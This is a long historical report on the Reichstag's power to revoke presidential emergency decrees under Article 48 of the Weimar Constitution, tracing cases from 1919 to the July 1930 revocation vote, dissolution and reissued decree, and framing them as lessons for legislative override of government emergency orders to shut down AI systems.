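# The Reichstag's power to revoke emergency decrees under Article 48, and what it teaches about legislative override of AI emergency orders

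## Article 48 and parliament's power to revoke emergency measures, 1919 to 1929

Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution gave emergency powers to the president of the German republic of 1919 to 1933. He could act against serious disorder without first asking the Reichstag, the elected parliament, but he had to revoke his measures if the Reichstag demanded it. Historians know the article mainly for its part in the republic's fall, but it also bears on proposals before lawmakers in 2026 to let governments shut down AI systems in an emergency. Its history suggests that a legislature needs more than a legal right to revoke such orders. When the Reichstag demanded revocation in July 1930, the president dissolved it the same day and soon brought the decrees back. The gaps that made this possible were in the constitution from the beginning, and at least one lawyer had described the worst of them by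 1924.

In this report, an AI emergency order is a government order to slow, restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system, or the data centre that runs it, because of an urgent danger. A legislative override is any rule by which a legislature can end an executive's emergency measure. Under a revocation rule, the measure continues until the legislature votes to end it, so its opponents need a majority. The government needs the majority under an approval rule, because the measure lapses by a fixed date unless the legislature votes to continue it.

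Article 48 was a revocation rule, so an emergency measure stood unless parliament voted to revoke it, whereas an approval rule makes a measure lapse unless parliament votes for it. The difference matters most when neither side has a majority. Suppose that in a house of 100, where any motion needs 51 votes, 45 members oppose a measure, 40 support it, and 15 will not vote for either side's motion. The measure stands under a revocation rule and lapses under an approval rule, although every member holds the same opinion in both cases. The same happens when the house is not sitting, unless the law suspends the approval deadline.

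### The text, and the articles around it

The article had five paragraphs. The first let the president use the army against a German state that failed in its duties under national law. The second, the core of the article, let him "take the measures necessary" to restore public safety and order if they were "seriously disturbed or endangered", with the army if need be. He could also temporarily suspend seven basic rights, which protected personal liberty, the home, private communications, free expression, assembly, association and property. The article did not define a serious disturbance or list the permitted measures. Clinton Rossiter points out in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, his 1948 study of crisis government, that this left both questions to the president and his cabinet.

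The third paragraph of Article 48 required the president to inform the Reichstag "immediately" of every measure. It also provided that "The measures are to be revoked upon the demand of the Reichstag", for which a simple majority was enough. The German wording, in German History in Documents and Images' *Die Weimarer Verfassung* (1919), is slightly more exact than the translation. The measures are *außer Kraft zu setzen*, "to be put out of force". On its face, the rule has the Reichstag make the demand and someone else revoke the measures, presumably the president, since the sentence before names him as the one who must inform the Reichstag.

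The fourth paragraph gave state governments a smaller version of the same power where delay would be dangerous, and either the president or the Reichstag could demand that they revoke their measures. The fifth paragraph read, "A national law shall prescribe the details," but the Reichstag never passed that law. The president could still use his powers because, as Rossiter notes, everyone understood that the government could act on the article alone. The Reichstag, however, was at a considerable disadvantage, because the law would have been the most natural place to set a deadline for carrying out a revocation demand or to bar reissue, meaning the return of a revoked measure in the same or similar form.

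The effect of a Reichstag demand to revoke a decree depended on Articles 50 and 54. Article 50 made every presidential order invalid without the countersignature of the chancellor or the competent minister. Article 54 required the chancellor and ministers to have the Reichstag's confidence, and any of them had to resign if the Reichstag expressly withdrew it. Together these articles gave parliament indirect influence over emergency decrees, since a cabinet that wanted to survive would hesitate to sign one that a majority was bound to reject. But an order revoking a decree was itself a presidential order, so on a literal reading of Article 50 it too needed a countersignature, and the Reichstag depended on both the president and a member of the cabinet to carry out its demand.

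Under Article 25, the president could dissolve the Reichstag, though "only once for the same reason", and an election had to follow within 60 days. Article 23 allowed the new Reichstag up to 30 more days before its first meeting, so there could be up to 90 days without a Reichstag able to vote. (The University of Würzburg's *Die Weimarer Reichsverfassung* has the full text.) Article 48 did not address this interval, so the president could dissolve the Reichstag while an emergency decree was in force, and the decree would remain in effect.

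On paper, a president who refused a revocation demand risked removal. Under Article 59, two-thirds of the Reichstag could impeach him before the Staatsgerichtshof, the constitutional court, for culpably violating the constitution. Under Article 43, the same majority could ask the voters to remove him. If the voters kept him, the result counted as his re-election and dissolved the Reichstag. A bare majority could therefore demand revocation, but enforcing the demand took two-thirds, and the president could dissolve the Reichstag first.

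### Why the framers settled for revocation

The National Assembly that wrote the constitution met in February 1919, and it chose Weimar largely because the town was quieter than Berlin. Separatists and extremists of left and right were trying to set up their own governments, and the Allied blockade was still in force. Since the revolution in November, a small group of Social Democrats around Friedrich Ebert, the future president, had been using dictatorial powers with no firm legal basis, and the delegates wanted to provide one. Dr. Ablass, a sponsor of Article 48, called it "a strong weapon which we cannot renounce under any circumstances".

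The Weimar delegates modelled Article 48 on the monarchy's emergency powers. Article 68 of the imperial constitution had let the Kaiser declare a state of war wherever public safety was in danger, under a Prussian law of 1851 that gave executive power to the army. The Kaiser answered to nobody for this. Rossiter credits the delegates with two liberal changes. They put civilian officials above the army, and they replaced the Kaiser with a president whose ministers depended on the Reichstag, which could itself demand revocation. The old arrangement was stricter in one respect, because the Prussian law set out the form and effects of a declaration in some detail, while Article 48 left these to a later law that was never passed.

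Some delegates wanted the whole cabinet to countersign emergency measures, or the Reichstag to approve them beforehand. Hugo Preuß, the law professor who had drafted the constitution, opposed both proposals. He thought they would weaken the article, and that the checks already in the text would keep the president to proper uses. He considered the power safely "built into the framework of the constitutional state". According to Rossiter, the debate passed over most of the dangers and focused on the Reichstag's control of the president. Dr. Cohn of the Independent Socialists dissented most sharply, attacking the assumption that the president would always be a loyal democrat with a democratic cabinet. The delegates passed the article by a large majority.

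Before the war, most German state constitutions had let the government issue decrees with the force of law in emergencies when the legislature was not in session, and governments had abused the power. Preuß also led the delegates in refusing to give the president a similar power. They thought that if the country ever needed law by decree, the Reichstag should authorise it through an enabling act, a statute lending some of its lawmaking power to the cabinet. They expected presidents to use Article 48 to put down uprisings, and don't seem to have imagined a president using it to make ordinary law while the Reichstag was in session.

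Rossiter writes that if the framers had realised Article 48 would become the basis for presidential lawmaking, they would "doubtless" have required the Reichstag's positive approval, which this report calls an approval rule. He argues that the burden of action fell too heavily on the Reichstag, and that requiring its approval would have kept it in session whenever the president used the article.

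Rossiter is probably right that the framers would have wanted something stronger, but his "doubtless" goes too far. Preuß had heard the case for prior approval and rejected it, on grounds that would have applied to an economic emergency as well. The Reichstag also did not ask to approve each decree when it lent the cabinet its lawmaking power in October 1923 and again in December. It set an expiry date and copied Article 48's rule that individual decrees must be revoked on the Reichstag's demand. Rossiter himself concedes that President Ebert might have had less success in the early years if he had needed positive approval.

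### How Ebert used the power

The usual count of Ebert's emergency decrees is 136. *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey 1992) gives that number for 1919 to 1923, along with six enabling acts. Rossiter's count of "more than 130" for the republic's first five years is consistent with this, and he also describes six enabling acts. Ebert held office until February 1925, so the total for his whole presidency may be a little higher. Even 136 is more than half of the 250-odd uses that Rossiter counts for the whole republic.

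Most of the early decrees dealt with violence. During the Communist risings of 1920 the government banned meetings, censored newspapers, made summary arrests, set up special courts that could pass death sentences, and sent troops into the Ruhr. In April 1920 the government of Saxony-Gotha tried to set up a soviet. Berlin sent a commissioner who ruled the state with dictatorial powers until it had elected a new assembly. He then left, and the government annulled his measures. This was roughly what the framers had in mind. But withdrawal could be slow. The index to the parliamentary minutes, the Reichstagsprotokolle, lists decrees of April and June 1920 for the districts of Düsseldorf, Arnsberg and Münster that the president repealed only in October 1921.

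Between 1919 and 1929 the Reichstag formally demanded the revocation of an emergency decree only once, on 16 December 1921. Members often moved such demands, but Rossiter finds that the house adopted only two in the republic's thirteen years, the second in July 1930. German History in Documents and Images' *Verordnung zum Schutze der Republik* (1922) recounts that members of Organisation Consul, a right-wing terrorist group, murdered the politician Matthias Erzberger in August 1921, and that Ebert responded with the first of several decrees for the protection of the republic. By December the opposition thought the danger had eased. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *The Weimar Republic*, a chronology, says the Reichstag repealed a "law" on 16 December on the opposition's initiative. Rossiter more precisely describes the measure as an emergency decree and the vote as a demand that the president revoke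 it. Ebert did so on 23 December.

So the rule worked within a week in one case. It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because Ebert had no disagreement with the Reichstag over the decree serious enough to risk a crisis, and the stated reason for the decree was fading anyway. The Reichstag adopted one demand for revocation in a period when some 136 decrees were issued. Cabinets may have avoided decrees that would provoke a demand because they knew they needed the Reichstag's confidence. The majority may also have mostly agreed with the decrees, or preferred that someone else take responsibility for them. Rossiter leans towards the first explanation for these years, and calls the mere expectation of disapproval "a healthy restraint". No president in this period wanted to keep a decree after the Reichstag had demanded its end.

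The Reichstag could also pass a statute altering or annulling a decree, and Rossiter says it did this several times. A statute changed the law directly, without the president having to revoke the decree, but it first had to go through the whole legislative procedure.

The courts did little to limit the president's emergency power. The Reichsgericht, the highest ordinary court, held that only the president or the Reichstag could decide whether the conditions for emergency action existed. It also held that the president could keep a measure in force for an unspecified period if he believed that ending it would bring the danger back. A decree would fail only for a plain procedural error or for "sheer willful misuse" of the power. This left the Reichstag's vigilance as more or less the only check on the president.

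### From riots to the currency, and the dissolution of March 1924

On 12 October 1922 Ebert and his chancellor, Joseph Wirth, used Article 48 to forbid speculation in foreign currencies. This was a new kind of decree, a piece of economic legislation justified by the argument that a collapsing currency could disturb public order as seriously as a riot. Rossiter is struck by how few people objected, though the index to the minutes has an entry for debate on the unlawful use of Article 48 in economic measures. Once parliament had accepted that economic distress counted as a disturbance of public order, it was difficult to name a law that a president could not make by decree.

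The cabinet still preferred enabling acts, which needed a two-thirds majority. In January 1923 French troops occupied the Ruhr, and by summer the government could not afford the passive resistance it was funding there. Chancellor Gustav Stresemann used Article 48 five times in two months, then asked the Reichstag for an enabling act. The act of 13 October 1923 let his cabinet take any measures it considered absolutely necessary in finance, the economy and social policy, even if they infringed basic rights in the constitution. The act excluded working hours, pensions and unemployment insurance, required the cabinet to report each decree at once, and let the Reichstag have any decree revoked on demand. It would expire on 31 March 1924, or earlier if any party left the government.

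That last condition was a stronger override than an ordinary approval rule because it required no vote, so one coalition party could end the cabinet's powers under the act by leaving the government. The Social Democrats left on 2 November, and the act lapsed after three weeks and 36 decrees. Stresemann then used Article 48 as a substitute, eight times in the remaining three weeks of his government. The expiry clause had worked, but government by decree continued because Article 48 gave the executive a second source of power with no such clause.

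The next chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, obtained a new enabling act on 8 December. Rossiter attributes the two-thirds majority to Marx's threat to have the Reichstag dissolved and govern through Article 48 if it refused. This act protected the basic rights and required secret consultation with two fifteen-member parliamentary committees before each decree. But it dropped the clause about the coalition and the ban on changing working hours and social insurance. The act was in force for ten weeks, until 15 February 1924, and the government issued more than seventy decrees under it. The decrees stabilised the currency and balanced the budget, and one repealed the eight-hour working day that the Social Democrats had written into law.

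Historians disagree about these acts. Stibbe presents them as a lesson the centre parties had learned from the war, that a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms was better than giving the army full powers and could even strengthen a democracy built on compromise. Rossiter judges the results almost as favourably. Both have a point about the October act, because parliament set its terms. In December, parliament seems to have accepted the terms because the alternative was worse.

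The Reichstag came back on 20 February, and members moved to amend or repeal particular decrees, as was their right under the enabling act. A newspaper report of 24 February, *Die Klippe des Ausnahmezustandes* (1924), predicted that Marx would say he could not consider the separate motions and would treat the matter as a question of confidence. On 26 February he told the house to accept or reject all seventy decrees as a unit. Few members wanted to throw out the currency reform to get back the eight-hour day, so in practice they would have been unable to revoke anything. The government argued that reopening the decrees would endanger the new currency. Its opponents replied that the motions had been public for weeks and the mark had not moved. The Reichstagsprotokolle also index debate on repealing or amending the decrees, and on whether the enabling act and the government's use of it were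 compatible with democratic principles. Ebert dissolved the Reichstag on 13 March.

The 1924 dissolution partly anticipated that of 1930. Chancellor Marx faced a Reichstag that might revoke his decrees, the president dissolved it before it could, and the Reichstag elected on 4 May left the decrees in force. Unlike in 1930, the decrees rested on an enabling act rather than Article 48, and no revocation demand had passed. The Auckland Star's *Reichstag Dissolved* (1924) reported a dissolution "by agreement" between Marx and the four principal parties, and in the last days the party leaders had been settling the timetable and arguing mostly about the election date. The Reichstag had also sat since June 1920, so only about three months of its four-year term remained. The parties were not so much defeated over the decrees as willing to drop the fight. Still, observers could see that a dissolution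 stopped revocation motions as surely as a government victory in the vote would have.

### What the lawyers disputed

A month later, in April 1924, Germany's constitutional lawyers debated Article 48 at Jena. Most of them, including Preuß and Richard Grau, author of a leading study of the article, held that the president could suspend the seven listed rights but had to respect the rest of the constitution. The main speakers, Carl Schmitt and Erwin Jacobi, disagreed. *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (de Wilde, 2010) summarises their case as being that the president could depart from the constitution's rule-of-law provisions if he had to in order to save its "political substance". Schmitt argued that the president could suspend an article, removing its force for a period, only if it protected one of the seven rights, but that the list did not forbid him to disregard other articles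 in a particular case while leaving them in force. The audience was unpersuaded, and Schmitt recorded his disappointment in his diary. Rossiter nonetheless thinks Schmitt's theory described actual practice better than the strict view did. Ebert's government, for instance, had set up special courts although Article 105 prohibited exceptional ones.

Endo (2024), in *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung*, describes another part of Schmitt's lecture that matters more for the revocation power. Schmitt held that even the president's emergency power had to leave a minimum of organisation intact: the president himself, a cabinet that needed the Reichstag's confidence, and the Reichstag. But he observed that the president had quite extraordinary power after a dissolution. Article 35 provided a committee to guard parliament's rights while the Reichstag was not sitting, but that committee could neither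 vote no confidence under Article 54 nor demand a revocation under Article 48. The only fixed limits on the president in the meantime were that he could not use Article 48 to postpone the election beyond 60 days or interfere with the right to vote. Schmitt did not propose a remedy. He said that if the bodies meant to act as controls failed, scholars should point out the legal consequences rather than invent new guarantees by clever interpretation.

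On Rossiter's reading, a decree stayed in force after the Reichstag demanded its revocation, until the president revoked it. The German wording and the week that passed in December 1921 both support this reading. Preuß, writing in 1923, called revocation on demand a constitutional duty, which the Reichstag could enforce through impeachment under Article 59. That remedy was weak because impeachment required a two-thirds majority. The same problem had already come up with the states. If the president demanded that a state government revoke its emergency measures, the state had to obey, but only the state government could revoke them. The national government's remedy was armed force, which it threatened but never used for this purpose. Preuß thought a Bavarian emergency decree of July 1922 was plainly unconstitutional, and he blamed the "fateful weakness" of the national government for Bavaria's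 going unpunished.

The text of Article 48 gives only a hint about whether revocation was retroactive. It uses the phrase *außer Kraft setzen* both for what the president may do to basic rights and for what he must do to his own measures if the Reichstag demands it. Suspending a right plainly takes effect from that day forward. If the phrase means the same thing in both places, so does a revocation, and closing a newspaper or collecting a fine under the decree would have been lawful at the time. That is the more natural reading, but it leaves people already harmed by a decree with no remedy, however quickly the Reichstag acts. Those who called for the implementing law in the 1920s wanted it to give such people better legal remedies.

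Whether the president could reissue a revoked decree is a harder question. Article 48 did not forbid it, and the framers knew how to write such a ban, since the article on dissolution let the president dissolve the Reichstag "only once for the same reason". A government lawyer could argue from this omission that reissue was allowed. The counterargument would be that a duty to revoke means nothing if the president may sign the same text again the next morning, and that doing so would be the kind of evasion Article 59 was meant to punish. Ebert's record does not settle the matter. In June 1922, six months after he had revoked the decree of 1921, right-wing terrorists killed the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, and Ebert issued another decree for the protection of the republic. But he was responding to a new murder, and the Reichstag passed a law on the same subject within weeks. A fair rule,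 which nobody wrote down, might have been that the president could issue a new decree in response to new facts but not in response to a lost vote.

Even the limit on dissolution was weaker than it looked, because it was unclear who could decide whether two dissolutions had the same reason. A president could largely avoid the limit by wording his reasons carefully. Ebert dissolved the Reichstag a second time in October 1924. Schmitt wrote an essay that year on repeated dissolution and another in 1925 on what "once" and "the same reason" meant in Article 25.

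The lawyers at Jena did agree that the implementing law was urgently needed. Schmitt went furthest. He argued that the framers had relied on countersignature and revocation to prevent abuse, but above all on this law arriving soon, and that if it never came, the constitution's other controls would lose their meaning. Endo cites a later critic, Kaiser, who objects that this makes the constitution depend on an ordinary statute. Preuß came round more slowly. In 1923 he still wanted the president to have as much freedom as possible, and thought the law could wait for calmer times. By May 1925 he had seen Bavaria's defiance and the economic decrees of autumn 1923, and voters had just elected Paul von Hindenburg, the old imperial field marshal, to succeed Ebert as president. Preuß now wrote that nobody should ever read Article 48 broadly, because a provision for protecting the constitutional order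 could become a means of undermining it. He called the implementing law an urgent necessity, but died that October.

The calmer times had arrived. From 29 January 1925 until 16 July 1930, Article 48 was used only to revoke decrees left over from Ebert's presidency. Some politicians suggested deleting it. The later Reichstagsprotokolle list a bill to insert a new Article 77a on emergency decrees by the government, which had its first reading and went to committee. Rossiter explains the inaction by saying that people who love liberty will not plan in peacetime how they will lose it, even when the plan would narrow a power that already exists. A simpler explanation may be that no party lost anything by leaving the article as it was while it went unused. The Reichstag had still not passed the law when Chancellor Hermann Müller's coalition broke up in March 1930 over how to pay for unemployment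 insurance.

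## July 1930: the decree, the vote to revoke it, the dissolution and the new decree

Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party succeeded Müller as chancellor on 30 March 1930. His cabinet had no majority and left out the Social Democrats, the largest party in the Reichstag. On 1 April he told the Reichstag that his government would be the last attempt to solve the country's most pressing problems with the house's help, a fairly open threat to use Article 48 and dissolve it. The index to the minutes, in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's entry *Ausnahmezustand* ("state of emergency"), lists exchanges about governing through Article 48 in fifteen sittings between March and July. In June the Reichstag passed a resolution calling for the missing law to implement Article 48, but the government had not produced one before the July decree.

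Curt Joël, the senior official in the justice ministry, had advised the cabinet in a memorandum on the conditions for using Article 48. *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Notverordnung* (Hensel, 1930), an article by a law professor at Königsberg, mentions press reports of this memorandum. Hensel had not seen it, but gathered that Joël saw constitutional objections to a finance decree even if the Reichstag let it stand. The Reich Chancellery's files, which the archive catalogue Archivportal-D lists by title, also include an opinion by a Professor Dorn on the use of Article 48 and the dissolution of the Reichstag. This may suggest that the government was considering the two steps together, but the catalogue dates the opinion only to 1930, so Dorn may have written it after the dissolution.

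### The deficit and the finance bill

Hensel traced the deficit to the good years after the currency reform of 1923–24. The government had let its spending grow as if prosperity would last, and from late 1926 it underestimated the warning signs. When trade declined, unemployment drove up the cost of welfare. The Young Plan, a new settlement of Germany's war reparations, brought some relief, but the government had used it up in advance. Nearly everyone agreed that the budget must balance. Taxes were the only remaining option, since neither large spending cuts nor new loans were possible for the moment.

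The first finance minister to try, Paul Moldenhauer, left office on 20 June after every party had spoken against his plans, and Hermann Dietrich took over six days later. The central article of the government's finance bill imposed a levy on public employees and a one-off surcharge on income tax. The government defended the levy by arguing that officials could not lose their jobs and would receive pensions, while thousands of other workers were being dismissed through no fault of their own. The Reichstag's tax committee then extended the levy to better-paid private employees outside the unemployment insurance scheme. These employees objected that they had no such security and would already be paying the 5 per cent income tax surcharge.

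Dietrich later told the Reichstag that the measures covered almost exactly the gap that unemployment insurance had opened. He said that closing it through income tax alone would have required a surcharge of 25 per cent.

### 16 July: the bill fails and returns as two decrees

Brüning defended the bill at its second reading on Tuesday 15 July, in a speech that Annaburger Wochenblatt's *Brüning in Verteidigung und Angriff* describes as eagerly awaited. The next morning he went to see Hindenburg. By evening a Mannheim newspaper reported, under the headline *Besondere Vollmachten für den Reichskanzler* (1930), that the president had reconfirmed powers he had given Brüning earlier. Brüning could put the finance programme into force through Article 48 if parliament would not pass it, and he could dissolve the Reichstag if it revoked the decrees. So the government had decided how to respond to a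 revocation demand before it issued a decree, and newspaper readers could know this.

On 16 July the Reichstag removed the bill's central article, though accounts usually say that it rejected the bill. According to the index of roll-call votes, Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Abstimmungen, namentliche*, the vote was on whether to keep Article II, the levy and the surcharge, which two members had moved to strike out. The government lost by 256 to 204. Brüning, pale and then red in the face according to Time's *GERMANY*, shouted over calls for his resignation that the government placed no further value on the debate. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1930* gives the vote as 256 to 193, a figure it takes from a chronicle published in 1992, but the government lost by more than fifty votes on either count. The index does not give the totals, but 204 is the better figure to use because it appears in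 the reports of that week.

In the same sitting the Communists forced a vote of no confidence, which failed. The Reichstag also rejected a motion from the Economic Party, a small party in Brüning's government, calling for immediate dissolution if the finance and insurance bills found no majority (Bayerische Staatsbibliothek, *Reichstag*, another part of the index). The cabinet survived, but it had no finance bill and no majority to pass one.

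Hindenburg issued two emergency decrees the same day. One contained the measures to cover the national deficit, including the levy, the income tax surcharge and a tax on unmarried people. The other let municipalities, which were also running out of money, tax drinks. The package also included a new municipal "citizens' tax", which critics called a poll tax. The decrees did not include the budget itself, which Hensel notes the government still meant the Reichstag to pass in the ordinary way.

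Rudolf Breitscheid, the Social Democratic leader, called the government's conduct "frivolous and outrageous". He said his party had practically been running after Brüning to reach an agreement, and he threatened a motion to revoke the decrees.

### 17 July: an offer to postpone the vote

On Thursday morning, opponents of the decrees could count on the Social Democrats, the Communists and a handful of Nazis, but these votes fell short of a majority. The German Nationalists, a conservative party led by the newspaper owner Alfred Hugenberg, held the deciding votes. Hugenberg and his colleague Ernst Oberfohren wrote to Brüning asking for immediate talks, and met him that afternoon.

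The next morning, the Social Democratic newspaper Vorwärts printed Hugenberg's terms in *Auf des Messers Schneide!* (1930). He wanted a genuinely right-wing national cabinet and a change of government in Prussia, the largest state, where the Social Democrats were in power. In return, his party would help postpone the vote on revocation until the last days of September. Brüning replied through the state secretary of the Chancellery that postponement was impossible and that he wanted an immediate decision. With the government parties' agreement, the Social Democratic motion went to the top of Friday's agenda.

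Vorwärts thought Hugenberg wanted to hold a revolver to the cabinet's chest until autumn. Because the decrees stayed in force unless the Reichstag revoked them, his offer would have let his party help keep them in place for more than two months without voting for them, while it went on denouncing them. Under an approval rule, he would have had to vote for the taxes or let them lapse. Vorwärts rejected this distinction, arguing that anyone who would not revoke the decrees approved of their contents.

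Late that evening, the budget committee took up the national revenue estimates, which had depended on the failed bill. The government parties moved to insert the expected figures, but too many of their members were missing and the Social Democrats would not help them. The Reichstag was therefore about to receive a budget with expenditure and no revenue. Meanwhile, Johann Viktor Bredt, the justice minister, gave a talk on Berlin radio about Article 48. He avoided mentioning the decrees, but assured listeners that the article could not be used to shut out the Reichstag and that parliament still had the last word.

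Around midnight the German Nationalist members split. Hugenberg's supporters left the party meeting, and a group around Count Kuno von Westarp, the former party leader, stayed. Forecasts that night were that 30 to 35 members would vote with Hugenberg for revocation and 20 to 26 would vote with Westarp against it.

### 18 July: the vote

The Reichstag met at ten on Friday morning with the galleries full. *236 gegen 221 Stimmen*, a report from the same day in the Merseburg newspaper Mitteldeutsche Neueste Nachrichten, describes the debate. Otto Landsberg, opening for the Social Democrats, argued that the president could use Article 48 only to restore public order and safety. The cabinet, he said, had instead used it to give two governing parties their taxes, the citizens' tax for the People's Party and the drinks tax for the Democrats. He warned that the precedent could have the gravest consequences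 for how people interpreted the article in future.

Joseph Wirth, now interior minister, answered first for the cabinet. As chancellor in 1922, he and Ebert had signed the first economic decree under Article 48. The Communists greeted him with his own most famous line, from the days after Rathenau's murder, that the enemy stood on the right. Wirth said that the step had not been easy for a convinced republican. He argued that this Reichstag could not form a majority, and that forming one after an election would be even harder. Social Democrats shouted back that Brüning did not want a majority. Wirth said that anyone who used Article 48 had to ask his conscience whether there was an emergency, and that he had done so. He described the legal position accurately, since no court would examine the question for him.

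Dietrich's defence was more practical. He said that if the government failed to act, order would soon be so disturbed that everyone would gladly accept its proposals. He also warned that without the money, the government might have trouble paying unemployment benefits or officials' salaries. The newspaper advised its readers not to worry too much, since the government had every reason to make the situation look bad just before a vote.

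The parties that voted to revoke the decrees agreed on little else. Oberfohren, speaking for the German Nationalists, attacked the taxes as socialist, then told the government to cut the budget further by emergency decree and to sell public property. His party was about to vote for revocation, but it had no objection to government by decree. The Nazis and Communists had no wish to protect parliament either, although Wilhelm Koenen, speaking for the Communists, called the decrees an act of fascist dictatorship.

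The motion passed by 236 to 221, the figures given by the Merseburg newspaper, Time and Weimarer Republik e.V. Some later accounts give 222 votes against, but that number has much weaker support. The index to the minutes lists the motion as number 2402, from Breitscheid and his colleagues, but misdates the decree to 26 July, after the Reichstag had been dissolved.

The Social Democrats, the Communists, the Nazis and most of the German Nationalists voted for revocation, while Westarp's group voted against it with the government parties. The first three parties had won 153, 54 and 12 seats at the 1928 election, or 219 in all. Even with all their members present, they needed at least 17 German Nationalists to reach 236 votes. The margin was 15, so the decrees would have survived by one vote if eight of those German Nationalists had followed Westarp. About 34 of the 491 members voted for neither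 side, more than twice the margin.

### The dissolution

As soon as the result was known, Brüning rose, opened a red folder and read out a presidential order dissolving the Reichstag under Article 25. The order's stated reason was that the house had voted that day to demand the revocation of the president's Article 48 decrees. The Communists shouted "Down with Hindenburg!" so loudly that nobody could follow the rest. A little after one o'clock the Reichstag's president, Paul Löbe, left his chair without formally closing the sitting, and the Communists sang the Internationale on their way out.

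Hindenburg had signed the dissolution order before the vote, as Mitteldeutsche Neueste Nachrichten reported, even though the order gave that vote as its reason. Preparing for a likely defeat was not improper, but it meant that nobody weighed the Reichstag's decision after it was made.

A second motion of no confidence was on that morning's agenda, but the Reichstag was dissolved before it could vote on it. The order mattered because losing that vote would have forced the cabinet to resign, while losing the vote on the decrees did not. Brüning therefore remained chancellor, and there was no parliament in place to vote him out.

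The dissolution complied with the letter of Article 25, which allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag "only once for the same reason". No president had dissolved a Reichstag for revoking decrees before, since Ebert had acted in March 1924 without waiting for a vote. The rule therefore gave the Reichstag no protection the first time it used its power against the president's wishes. It could have caused difficulty only if the next Reichstag had also demanded revocation, and even then its protection was doubtful. The order of July 1930 referred to a particular vote on particular decrees, so a government lawyer could have argued that a vote on a different decree was a different reason.

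In a letter to Brüning that refers to the Reichstag's decision of "today", Hindenburg revoked the two decrees in accordance with that decision. He acted at once, whereas Ebert had taken a week to carry out the Reichstag's demand of December 1921. In the same letter, Hindenburg asked the cabinet to propose new decrees soon, within Article 48, to put the public finances in order. The Freiburger Zeitung published the letter on 21 July, according to *Die Endphase der Weimarer Republik*, a set of teaching materials.

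### 26 July: what came back

For eight days there was no finance decree, until Hindenburg signed the "Decree for the Relief of Financial, Economic and Social Emergencies" on 26 July. It restored the revoked measures and added a good deal to them.

| Subject | Decrees of 16 July | Decree of 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on public employees, income tax surcharge, tax on the unmarried | Included | Included again in substance |
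| Municipal citizens' tax and drinks tax | Included | Included again in substance |
| National budget for 1930 | Left to the Reichstag | Put into force, subject to a later statute |
| Unemployment insurance | Not included | Contributions raised by one percentage point, benefits cut |
| Health insurance and war pensions | Not included | Pending reforms put into force |
| Aid for the eastern border regions | Not included | Included |

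Hensel compared the texts that summer and found some differences between the old and new tax measures, but he thought none important enough to make the new decree a legally different measure. The president therefore could not suppose that the Reichstag would have accepted it. A Dutch chronicle, *Regering negeert Rijksdag*, makes the point more bluntly, describing the measures as tax increases that a majority had expressly rejected eight days before.

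The new decree kept some of the Reichstag's work. Its reforms of unemployment insurance, health insurance and war pensions mostly followed the bills as the house and its committees had amended them at second reading. But the Reichstag had not passed those bills, and the government now chose which amendments to keep.

The most important addition to the new decree was the budget. On 16 July the government had decreed taxes but left the Reichstag its oldest power, approving the budget as a whole. On 26 July it took over that power as well. Richard Grau had argued in a newspaper on 23 July that only an ordinary statute could enact a budget, and that a decree could at most authorise spending temporarily. The drafters seem to have had this objection in mind, because they put the budget into force "subject to" its later adoption by law. Hensel doubted that the distinction made much practical difference.

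The revocation demand ended two narrow decrees, and one broad decree followed. The cabinet wanted the insurance reforms anyway and would have had to get them through somehow, so the vote can't fairly be blamed for all of the expansion. But the vote led to the dissolution, which removed the body that would otherwise have dealt with the reforms. Hensel noticed that the government's justification was circular, because part of the emergency it now cited was the absence of a parliament to pass a budget, which the government had itself brought about.

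### Seventy-nine days without a Reichstag

The Merseburg newspaper had expected an early election because it reasonably assumed that the government urgently needed the money the Reichstag had just refused it. Once the president had decided to raise the money by a new decree, the government had no need to hurry. It set the election for 14 September, 58 days after the dissolution (the constitution allowed up to 60). The new Reichstag first met on 13 October, 29 days after the election (the constitution allowed up to 30).

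For 79 days, from 26 July through 12 October, no Reichstag could demand the revocation of the new finance decree or of a decree against the misuse of weapons that Hindenburg had issued on 25 July. Both decrees appear in Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*. By the time members could table a motion against the finance decree, the budget year that had begun in April was more than half over.

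Turnout at the election was 82 per cent. The Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107 and became the second-largest party, and the Communists rose from 54 to 77. The Social Democrats fell from 153 to 143 but remained the largest party. The German Nationalists, whose split had decided the vote in July, fell from 73 to 41. Volksfreund (1930), a Social Democratic newspaper in Karlsruhe, reported a provisional count of 575 members in the new house, and the final number was 577. The Nazi party newspaper, the Völkischer Beobachter, called the result a plebiscite in the title of its 16 September article, *Der Volksentscheid des 14. September* (1930).

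If the election was a plebiscite on the decrees, the government lost. The five largest parties in Brüning's cabinet had won 171 of 491 seats in 1928 and now had 160 of 577. The four parties that had supplied the votes for revocation now held 368 seats, more than the 289 needed for a majority. But Wirth had been right about the next Reichstag. The Communists, Nazis and German Nationalists had 225 seats, 64 short of a majority, so they could revoke a decree only if the Social Democrats voted with them again.

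## Attempts to revoke decrees from October 1930 to March 1933

From October 1930 until Brüning left office as chancellor, the Social Democrats followed a policy of toleration, under which they opposed the government's programme but voted against demands to revoke its emergency decrees. Without their support, the Communists, Nazis and German Nationalists were 64 votes short of a majority.

Revocation needed only a majority of the votes cast. The three parties that wanted it had 225 seats, and the remaining parties, excluding the Social Democrats, had 209. If the Social Democrats had abstained in a fully attended vote, the government could have lost even with all those parties behind it. To keep a decree in force, the Social Democrats had to vote against revoking it, however much they disliked its contents.

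### Why the Social Democrats tolerated Brüning

After the September election, the party had little reason to rule out further Nazi gains at the next one. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930* gives this as the reason for the party's vote that month, because an attempt to revoke the latest decrees could have led to another dissolution.

The Social Democrats also risked losing power in Prussia. Harsch (1993), in *German Social Democracy and the Rise of Nazism*, notes that Prussia had two-thirds of Germany's population and land, and that a Social Democrat headed its government. The party governed there with the Centre, Brüning's own party, and could hardly expect the coalition to survive if the Social Democrats brought down his national government.

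In return for their votes, the Social Democrats got some say over the decrees' contents. The decree of 1 December 1930 consisted mostly of spending cuts, but according to Weimarer Republik e.V. it also included benefits for workers that the party had negotiated, such as exempting the unemployed from health insurance contributions. Revoking the whole decree would have removed these benefits too.

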